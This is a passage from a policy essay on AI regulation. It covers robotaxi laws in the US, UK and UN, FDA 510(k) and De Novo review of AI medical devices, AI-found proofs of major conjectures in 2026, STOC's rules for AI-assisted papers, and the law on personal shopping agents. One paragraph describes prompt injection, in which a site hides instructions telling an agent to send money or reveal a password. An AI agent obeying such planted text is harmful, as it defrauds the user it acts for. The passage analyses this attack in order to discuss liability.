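Cities have to deal with the blocked streets but often have little power over the permits. In California, state agencies decide where robotaxis may operate. San Francisco took its complaints to Washington in July 2026 after traffic jams on 4 July and the failures during the power cut, as DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*. Morrison has taken up one of these complaints, telling companies that emergency crews do not bring extra people to move stranded cars and that such interference is "not acceptable". But a federal agency is poorly placed to decide which streets a fleet should avoid during a parade, so there is a good case for leaving such decisions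 to cities even under a national law.

Safety groups have objected more to the wording of the bills than to the technology. When Congress considered similar legislation in 2017 and 2018, pedestrian and cycling groups wanted protection for people outside the car. Some senators feared that companies would get exemptions years before new standards replaced the old ones. Senator Ed Markey, who opposed the earlier Senate bill, published a report in March 2026. In it, he criticised companies for saying too little about their remote operations and called for clear safety benchmarks.

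Trial lawyers opposed the earlier bill because they feared that binding arbitration would keep injured people out of court. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, says the biggest obstacle to safer cars is the industry that profits from car accidents. Lawyers do have money at stake, but so do the companies. Giving up the right to sue by accepting an app's terms would be a loss for passengers, regardless of the lawyers' motives.

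### The British and United Nations designs

Britain and the United Nations vehicle forum both have someone other than the manufacturer check the system before the public uses it.

| Design | Check before use | Required level of safety | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act (bill) | Company writes a safety case; regulator can ask to see it | No unreasonable risk | Left to state law |
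| BUILD America 250 (bill) | Company shows safety through a safety case | At least as safe as a human-driven vehicle | Left mostly to existing law |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Government authorises the vehicle | Careful and competent human driver | The authorised company |
| UN draft regulation | National authority audits, tests and approves | Competent and careful human driver | Left to national law |

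Under Britain's Act, a vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the carmaker or software developer, accepts responsibility for how it drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light while driving itself, the regulator can fine the company or suspend the authorisation. A person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", can't be prosecuted for how the car drove, but must take over when the system signals them to and remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If there is no user-in-charge, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

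Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so an injured pedestrian does not have to prove that the software was defective. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime to give the regulator false safety information or withhold safety information from it, and senior managers can be personally liable. This offence is aimed at the kind of conduct California officials accused Cruise of.

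The British safety standard is also stricter than a comparison with average drivers, because some drivers are neither careful nor competent. Waymo's published results compare its vehicles with average drivers, so they would not be enough to show whether Waymo meets the British standard.

The Act is not yet fully in force. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small pilots of taxi and bus services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

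The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules that its members can adopt. In many countries, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and other members that apply the same UN regulation recognise that approval. The forum's first rule for automated driving, Regulation 157, took effect in 2021. It covered Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

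A rule for each manoeuvre would never cover everything a driverless taxi does, so the forum turned to a general regulation for automated driving. The draft requires a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, tests on tracks and roads, and reports once the vehicles are in use. A working party approved it in January 2026 and sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. If adopted then, it would take effect in about January 2027 at the earliest. The forum also prepared a parallel text for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

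Approval in advance requires officials with enough expertise to judge the evidence, and a slow authority could keep a safer car off the road. Approval also can't prove much about events as rare as deaths. Its main advantage is that someone without a financial interest reads the safety case before the first passenger gets in.

### Why the rules came late

Under these laws and proposals, the question is whether a system can drive safely in stated conditions, and the answer doesn't depend on how far AI is from general AI. They are therefore a good example of a use-based approach, even though many of the duties fall on the developer.

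Yet the approach did not produce timely rules. The House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act without opposition in 2017, three years before Waymo opened its driverless service to the public. The Senate version never reached a vote, and a second House bill stalled in 2021. Lawmakers had expected the technology, but they disagreed about state powers, truckers' jobs and the right to sue, and better forecasts would not have settled those disputes.

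The delay had some benefits. The 2026 bill mentions school buses and emergency vehicles, both of which caused trouble for robotaxis during the delay. Meanwhile, states issued permits and could withdraw them, as California did with Cruise, and NHTSA could press for recalls even without a standard for automated driving. Morrison now hopes to finish federal requirements on driving behaviour, with tests to measure it, before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. By then, Waymo will have carried the public in driverless cars for more than eight years.

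## Medical devices: a law that tests whether a product is new

American law gives an unusual medical device a permanent route to market, whereas an unusual car needs a temporary exemption from federal standards. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides for each device whether a similar one is already on sale. If so, the company usually applies for 510(k) clearance. If not, a device of low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route, and most of the lowest-risk devices need no review before sale.

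Software counts as a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Software that only handles a hospital's administration or encourages healthy habits generally does not count, according to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024).

### The equivalence test

In a 510(k) application, the company names an older device, the predicate, and tries to show that its own is "substantially equivalent". FDA reviewers go through up to five steps:

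1. They confirm that the predicate is legally on the market.
2. They compare the intended uses. If these differ, the new device is not equivalent.
3. They compare the technology. If it is the same, the new device is equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, they ask whether the difference raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the device is not equivalent.
5. If it doesn't, they check whether the company's evidence shows that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

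"Intended use" means the general purpose of a device, so two products can have the same intended use even if they look for different diseases. New technology can pass the fourth step if the old safety questions still cover it. For example, a neural network that marks suspicious spots for a radiologist raises the same questions as an older program with hand-written rules, such as how many tumours it misses and how many false alarms it gives. Software that sends its result straight to the patient raises a new question, because no doctor will check the image for mistakes.

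A device with no equivalent falls by default into Class III, the highest of three risk classes, even if it is not very dangerous. De Novo lets the FDA move it to a lower class, usually with special controls, such as particular tests or monitoring after sale. The decision also creates a new type of device that other companies can use as a predicate, so later devices of that type are not legally new.

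The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). The list is incomplete because the FDA finds these devices by searching public summaries for AI terms, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* reports that 96 percent of the 1,247 devices listed in July 2025 had come through 510(k). A study described by RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, counted 903 AI devices up to August 2024, of which 877 came through 510(k) and only 22 (2 percent) through De Novo.

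### Two tools that read medical images

In February 2018 the FDA granted De Novo classification to ContaCT, software that checks CT scans of the brain for signs of a blocked artery and alerts a stroke specialist. Later that year the agency cleared Aidoc's BriefCase as equivalent to ContaCT. BriefCase flagged scans with suspected bleeding inside the skull so that a radiologist would read them first.

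A blocked artery and a bleed are different conditions, and drugs that dissolve clots can make a bleed much worse. But both products had the same general purpose of getting an urgent scan to a specialist sooner, and a specialist would still read it. *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, a study of AI for intensive care, lists BriefCase among three tools that differed substantially from their predicates, which were for different conditions, body parts and types of image.

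IDx-DR detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the photographs. No device already on the market gave such a result by itself, so the product went through De Novo review, and the FDA granted the request in 2018.

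The company tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The software detected about 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared about 90 percent of the others. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, it would miss about 26 of them and refer about 80 others unnecessarily. The 26 might not find out for another year, a kind of risk that no earlier device had raised.

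The table applies the four tests of novelty to both products as they were in 2018.

| Test | BriefCase | IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|
| Is the technique new? | No, neural networks already read images | No, for the same reason |
| Does a machine now do what only people did? | Hardly, since ContaCT already flagged urgent scans | Yes, it gives a screening result |
| Does a responsible human drop out? | No, a radiologist reads every scan | Yes, at the point of screening |
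| Does existing law give no answer, or a wrong one? | No, 510(k) applied | No, De Novo applied |

The FDA's decision followed the second and third tests, not the first. IDx-DR was a new application, but it did not need a new law because Congress had already provided a route for devices without a predecessor. That still left open who would answer for a mistake, so the company accepted liability for its software's performance and bought malpractice insurance. In 2020 a competitor, EyeArt, obtained 510(k) clearance with IDx-DR as its predicate.

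### Where the chains of equivalence lead

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 back through their predicates, the earlier devices to which they were judged substantially equivalent. More than a third had an immediate predicate without AI, and in radiology the task often changed along the chain of predicates. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for 2024. Of the 141 predicates it identified, 50 were not on the FDA's AI list. The study covered 168 devices, about two thirds of the 253 that the list later showed for that year.

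A predicate without AI is not alarming in itself. If software now outlines the heart, which a technician used to do by hand, reviewers can compare the two outlines. A long chain of predicates is more worrying, because small differences can accumulate. Suppose the first tool finds 95 percent of bleeds, and each successor passes if it is no more than two percentage points worse than its predicate. The fifth successor could find only 85 percent even though each one passed. The two studies traced the devices' ancestry but did not measure whether accuracy had fallen.

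Public evidence about accuracy is often missing. Only 29 percent of the summaries that Almarie and colleagues read gave both sensitivity (the share of sick people a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). Fewer than one in six reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the test data. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of those devices to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had studies that measured outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Lunde attributes the lack of rigorous evaluation partly to reliance on predicates. Companies often test image software on stored scans, which can show whether it finds a disease but not whether patients do better.

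*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices, and MedTech Dive reports that 60 of them had a total of 182 recall events. About 43 percent of recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled. Ren and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found more recalls among devices with no public information on clinical studies.

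These associations do not show that a trial would have prevented the faults. A recall may also concern a scanner's hardware rather than its AI. The 2023 study of predicates found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI component. The health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the figures in the study of 950 devices.

### The case for 510(k)

A company that claims equivalence must still test its device. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that the predicate determines a new device's product class, its special controls and the safety and effectiveness information needed to show equivalence. When the FDA writes good controls for the first device of a type, every later device of that type has to meet them too.

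The 510(k) route is also faster. In 2024 the median review took 151 days for 510(k) and 372 for De Novo, according to Almarie and colleagues. De Novo reviews presumably take longer partly because the devices are unfamiliar. Even so, requiring De Novo review for every new version of a familiar tool would delay some improvements by months and take reviewers away from products like IDx-DR.

Defenders can also point out that about 94 percent of the 950 devices had no recall. The absence of a recall is weaker evidence than it looks, because a hospital can easily fail to notice a missed diagnosis, and a radiologist who overrules the software may never report doing so.

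The case for 510(k) is strongest when a clinician checks the output and the predicate does nearly the same task, and weaker when the product is for a different disease or type of scan than its predicate. The FDA could keep the route but limit gradual decline in accuracy, for instance by requiring companies to publish a new device's accuracy beside that of the first device in its chain of predicates.

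### Devices that change after approval

Developers can improve AI software by retraining it, but a significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new application. A predetermined change control plan lets a company get permission for changes in advance. The plan describes the changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company might plan to retrain a tool for another make of scanner and release the update only if the tool still finds 90 percent of bleeds in a fixed set of scans. If the company wanted the tool to detect another disease, it would have to apply again.

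The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress authorised them. Only 28 of the 168 devices that Almarie and colleagues studied had plans. When another company uses a device with a plan as a predicate, the FDA compares the new device with the version it originally reviewed, not with a later update, so the updates do not lengthen the chain of predicates.

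The plans suit changes that a company can specify and test before release. They work less well for a model that keeps learning during use. As of November 2024, the FDA had not authorised any such device.

### Products built on general-purpose models

A general-purpose model can summarise a consultation, suggest a diagnosis and answer a patient's questions, and no single predicate device does all three. According to the FDA's 2024 paper, general-purpose models are generally not devices, because their developers do not intend them for a particular medical use. A company that builds a medical product on such a model is responsible for the finished product, even if it knows little about how the developer trained the model.

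The equivalence test becomes difficult at two steps. At the second step, reviewers may be unable to say where the intended use ends. A tool for summarising consultations could invent a diagnosis nobody had mentioned, and a tool for looking up interactions between herbs and drugs could start recommending a different treatment. At the fourth step, the FDA thought a generative product would probably raise different questions of safety and effectiveness even if its intended use matched the predicate's. It would then need De Novo classification or premarket approval.

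The Medical Futurist reports that, as of September 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI or a large language model. A narrow product can still benefit from broad training. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the agency gave 510(k) clearance that month to chest X-ray software derived from a foundation model, another name for a general-purpose model. The software finds and locates abnormalities such as lung nodules, a task for which predicates exist. Clearance depends more on the range of tasks the finished product performs than on the range its underlying model can perform.

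In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices, with 26 questions for the public. It proposes judging risk on two scales. The first measures a device's autonomy, from giving information, to directing someone's action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The second measures how much harm a wrong output could do. The FDA is also considering tests modelled on the training and licensing of doctors (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). A product would first be tested on benchmarks for knowledge and safety. The company would then confirm the results in clinical conditions, perhaps by running the product alongside normal care without letting it affect treatment.

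This approach reflects the fact that nobody can test every question a user might type, just as medical schools cannot test students on every case. The FDA asks whether it could tolerate more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts that it will, because in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to do this for other devices. She also objects that the paper does not explain how companies should set pass marks for products whose answers vary.

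Model developers could voluntarily file information about their models with the FDA, which device companies could then refer to with permission. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The device company would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective, and find a way to detect when the developer changes the model.

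Covington points out that the paper does not say which generative products count as devices at all. Whether a product is a device depends on what its maker intends it for, as shown by the maker's claims, the product's design and how it is sold. Millions of people can therefore ask a general chatbot about their symptoms while its developer maintains that it is not a medical product. A company that sells the same model as a diagnostic tool would need the FDA's permission, even though a wrong answer could do the same harm in both cases.

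The FDA had received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice, by the time RAPS published *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but warns that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is among the FDA's priorities for guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, but Covington thinks formal policy on generative devices could take months or years.

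The FDA may have to rule on a product before then, as it did with the first change control plans. If it grants De Novo classification to a device built on a general-purpose model, competitors can cite that device as a predicate. The more narrowly the agency words the first device's intended use, the fewer products can claim to be equivalent to it.

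## Research mathematics and personal agents

In 2026, general-purpose models solved famous open problems in mathematics and began to act as personal agents that send email and buy things for their users. Both uses have precedents. Computers have helped to prove theorems since the 1950s, and American law has had rules for "electronic agents" since 1999.

### What computers did in mathematics before

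In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their argument reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 small arrangements of regions. A computer spent more than 1,000 hours checking these, a task nobody could have done by hand.

In 1996, a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which dates from the 1930s and says that three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false. EQP searched for about eight days, combining equations by fixed rules until it found a proof that no person had suggested. But it could only manipulate equations, and William McCune, who wrote it, had to state the problem as equations and choose how the program searched.

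Proof checkers take a proof written in a formal language and confirm that every step follows from the rules. One of them, Lean, has been open source since 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In 2021 Lean users confirmed part of a proof that Peter Scholze had devised himself. The proof was so intricate that he knew he might have missed something, Quanta Magazine (2021) reported.

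Even in 2025, AI mostly made small improvements to known results. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36.

### Five famous problems in seven months

| Date (2026) | Problem | Answer | How people checked it |
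|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Unit distance conjecture (1946) | False | Mathematicians read the proof |
| 20 July | Jacobian conjecture (1939) | False in three or more dimensions | Short calculation, Isabelle and Lean |
| 6 October | Unique Games Conjecture (2002) | True | Lean |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis (1859) | True | Lean and other checking programs |
| 4 December | Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | False | Lean, for one counterexample |

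The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Paul Erdős conjectured that this number grows only barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one person ran the model and two others verified the proof, but the paper has no human author. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) reports that Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result produced autonomously by AI that he found exciting in itself.

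The model's method was less original than its result. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". It applied known tools where nobody seems to have used them before. Human mathematicians improved substantially on its result within weeks.

By October that criticism no longer applied to every result. OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version in Lean. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It holds that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from those in which hardly any can. Researchers expect that no efficient method exists for NP-hard problems. The conjecture would imply that, for many optimisation problems,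 even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard too. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the primes, lie on one line. It implies a limit on how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Claude did raise the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had developed with Claude.

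In December OpenAI published six papers on exotic spheres, spaces that can be matched continuously but not smoothly to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) explains that Lean checked the existence of one such sphere, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI also claims in the papers that there are infinitely many, but the Lean proof does not cover this. Kim Morrison, who helped to develop a method used in one of the papers, notes in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (2026) that the Lean proof uses a different argument. Morrison has started to formalise the other argument and invited people to use their own AIs to help.

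### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is the easiest of the five to follow in detail. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map sends nearby points to different places, so a point's starting position can be worked out from where it ended and a rough idea of where it started. The conjecture was that a polynomial map whose determinant is a non-zero constant can be reversed everywhere.

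Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, works through the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. With u = 1 + xy, the map is:

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z)

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output alone isn't enough to tell which point it came from. A reader can check this by hand. For the second point, the output's last coordinate is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0.

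Finding the map was much harder than checking it. A map of degree seven in three variables has only 360 coefficients to adjust, but its determinant can have terms up to degree 18, and more than 1,300 unwanted coefficients must all be zero. Tao therefore thinks a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find the map.

Mathematicians soon worked out why the map exists. Tao's version has three main steps:

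1. Multiply a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) arises in three ways, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. This multiplication can't be reversed globally.
2. Require the linear factor to have a different root from the quadratic. A small change in the factors moves the roots only slightly, so it remains clear which root belongs to which factor. The multiplication can therefore be reversed locally.
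3. The two factors have five coefficients between them. Impose two equations on these, which leaves a three-dimensional shape. With the right choice, the shape is ordinary three-dimensional space in different coordinates, and rewriting the multiplication in those coordinates gives the counterexample.

Tao calls the last step a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

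A person chose the question and people supplied the explanation, but an AI model found the counterexample, which mathematicians had failed to find for 87 years. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, report that Akhil Mathew prompted the question, Claude Fable did work leading to the map and Alpöge announced it. They verified the counterexample in the proof checker Isabelle, and others verified it in Lean the same day. Tao used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of his calculations.

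### Checking a proof that nobody can read

Alpöge and Claude divided the work differently on the Riemann proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account. He began with a simpler setting, then steered the search towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made a key suggestion near the end. The result was about 17 million lines of Lean.

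A proof checker can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement. Reviewers compared the proof's conclusion with the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's community library. They also rebuilt the proof independently, ran several checking programs and confirmed that the main results used only Lean's standard axioms. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the proof the next day.

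Understanding it will take much longer, and Alpöge is still working to absorb the mathematics. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that a version the AI wrote in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it pays.

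OpenAI's October results included a proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have since come to understand the proof.

### What the proofs show about generality

EQP could only do algebra, whereas general-purpose models can also write software and draft letters. For the unit distance problem, the model combined ideas from distant fields, which is closer to what people mean by general intelligence than searching through equations. These are good reasons to see the proofs as progress towards general AI.

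But mathematical proofs, unlike most work, can be checked reliably. Suppose a model has one chance in 10,000 of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. With a reliable checker, 10,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of producing a correct proof, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, someone who picks one of the answers at random still has only one chance in 10,000 of picking a correct proof. OpenAI used 10,000 agents for its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the model took 88 hours, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’* (2026). Those agents were probably not independent, but checking still lets a company use a lot of computing power to get a reliable result.

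Developers can also use a proof checker in training, by rewarding a model for each proof that passes. No program can check a bathroom design or a legal strategy as reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for freelance projects, but it accepted far too much bad work.

Checking can't fully explain the successes, because it helps only if the model sometimes produces a correct idea. In the Jacobian example, even a very large number of random attempts would probably have found nothing, so the models must have become much better at choosing what to try. That skill may help in other fields, though people there may have trouble telling when it has worked.

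Public successes also leave out the failures. thezvi's post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown, who said in August that the company had tried other major problems without success. Without the number of attempts, nobody outside the companies can calculate a success rate. The role of earlier human work can also be hard to establish. Hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tristan Buckmaster posted about his own progress with Alpöge. Their work built on a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Rumours had circulated about the origins of OpenAI's proof, and Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company denied all the allegations.

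The ability tests described earlier barely measure any of this. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise that part of its score. A model can be far better at mathematics than the well-educated adult the scale uses as its standard, and still lack the memory or judgement that adult uses every day. The 250,000-page document suggests that a model's abilities can be uneven even within mathematics, since explaining a proof to people is part of a mathematician's job and no proof checker can test whether an explanation is clear.

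### STOC's rules for AI-assisted papers

Mathematics passes the second test of novelty, because models now find proofs that only people could have found before. It partly passes the third, because a paper can appear without a human author. Little of this needs regulation, since a mistaken theorem rarely injures anyone, although results about encryption can affect everyone who relies on it. The institutions that decide which research deserves attention face most of the pressure.

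One of these is the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its organisers worried that people could now use AI to solve important problems without understanding them, and then be unable to answer basic questions about their own papers. In August, Feige (2026) had observed in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI was increasingly matching the quality of papers at major conferences.

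For its 2027 meeting, STOC adopted several experimental rules:

- All authors must be human and named, and nobody may appear on more than five submissions.
- Authors must post their papers publicly and disclose any substantive use of AI.
- An author must appear in a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the work. AI may help with the slides but not give the talk.
- Reviewers may use AI with the authors' consent, but remain responsible for their decisions.

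The five-paper limit does not seem to have reduced the volume much. The two previous meetings received about 800 submissions each, and the organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The STOC list has 1,665. It might have been higher without the limit, but a per-author cap can't stop many more people from submitting one or two papers each.

The video requirement is better aimed at the problem. According to the STOC instructions, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits, so even a correct proof of an important theorem could be rejected. That seems defensible because the conference exists to help researchers learn from one another as well as to collect true theorems. However, authors can rehearse a recorded talk, perhaps from an AI-written script. A few live questions would be harder to prepare for, but asking them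 about 1,665 papers would take a great deal of reviewers' time.

### How personal agents work

A personal agent is a general-purpose model with access to its user's accounts. The user connects an email, calendar or shop account and describes what they want. The model reads a page or message and chooses an action, such as clicking a button or writing a reply. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the task is done or the agent needs the user's input.

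OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that they can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects. Meta's rival agent is called Muse. Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts in a month and a half, according to the broadcaster CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026). That figure doesn't measure how often people let the agent spend money.

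Software has bought things without supervision for decades. Trading programs buy shares, and eBay raises a user's bid automatically up to a limit. In those cases a person sets the item and the price in advance. But someone can tell a personal agent to "find my mother a birthday present", and the agent has to decide what to buy, where to buy it and whether the seller looks honest.

### What the 1999 law settles

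The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act is a model law from 1999 that every American state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if "no individual was aware of" what they did. A federal law of 2000 has a similar rule. So neither the seller nor the person using the program can get out of a sale just because a program made the purchase.

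The drafters treated an electronic agent as a tool, so the person who uses it is generally responsible for what it does. Their official commentary says that AI might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and leaves courts free to interpret the definition accordingly. Dots and Muse probably fit the definition as written.

### Mistakes, fraud and sites that refuse agents

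The Act covers agents' errors in much less detail. It lets a person cancel a transaction after making an error with a seller's program, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the program gave no chance to correct it. The person must act promptly and must not have benefited from the goods. But this rule covers errors "made by the individual". If the person's own agent orders 100 instead of 10, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Under that law, a buyer usually can't undo a sale unless the seller knew or should have known about the error, or enforcing the sale would be grossly unfair.

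Courts have some experience with mistakes by machines. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court examined what the programmer had known and upheld the trades. This approach is difficult to apply to a language model that buys a birthday present, because nobody at OpenAI writes instructions for that particular purchase.

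Treating the agent as a tool gives sellers certainty but makes users pay for faults that only the developer can fix. Letting users disown their agents' purchases would be worse for sellers, who would have good reason to block agents altogether. Legislators could instead extend the existing rule on errors so that the developer bears the loss when an agent gives the user no chance to review an unusual purchase. Developers could then choose between adding a confirmation step and paying for mistakes.

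Fraud raises a similar problem. A dishonest website can hide instructions for an agent to send money or reveal a password, which is known as prompt injection. American law limits what consumers lose when a thief uses their bank card, but the protection for bank transfers generally excludes transfers made by someone to whom the customer gave access. A customer whose agent is tricked did authorise the agent, but not the payment to the thief. It is unclear whether the exception applies to an agent, because the rule refers to a "person".

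The Act also doesn't require any website to deal with agents. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 because the agent in Perplexity's browser was shopping in customers' Amazon accounts. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, finding that the agent probably entered accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court soon put the order on hold. The judge's reasoning resembles *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which an appeals court held that users' permission was not enough once Facebook had told Power Ventures to stay out.

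A site has legitimate reasons to refuse agents, since they can overload it or expose its customers to fraud. But Amazon also sells its own shopping assistant and earns money from advertisements that an agent might ignore. If agents always need a site's permission, large platforms can decide which agents their customers may use. This is a competition issue, which neither computer crime law nor electronic contract law is designed to address.

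### Older uses that people call new

Credit scoring, translation and chatbots often appear in debates about new AI, although all three are more than 50 years old. The table compares them with mathematics and personal agents.

| Use | New technique? | New task for a machine? | Does a responsible human drop out? | Does existing law fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | Partly | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely |
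| Personal agents | Partly | Yes | Yes, when the agent acts alone | On mistakes, fraud and access |
| Credit scoring | Usually not | No | Often, for routine loans | Mostly not |
| Translation | Yes, since about 2016 | No | In everyday use | Rarely |
| Chatbots | Yes, in current ones | Partly | Often | Less than companies have argued |

Fair Isaac sold its first credit scoring system in 1958. Since the 1970s, American law has banned discrimination in lending and required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. These rules apply whatever method the lender uses. A complicated model can make it harder to give an accurate reason, but the lender is still clearly responsible for giving one.

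In 1954 a computer with a vocabulary of 250 words translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English in a demonstration by IBM and Georgetown University. Today's models translate far better, so machine translation is useful in more places, but the task is the same. A court or hospital still has to decide when a mistake would be serious enough to require a human interpreter.

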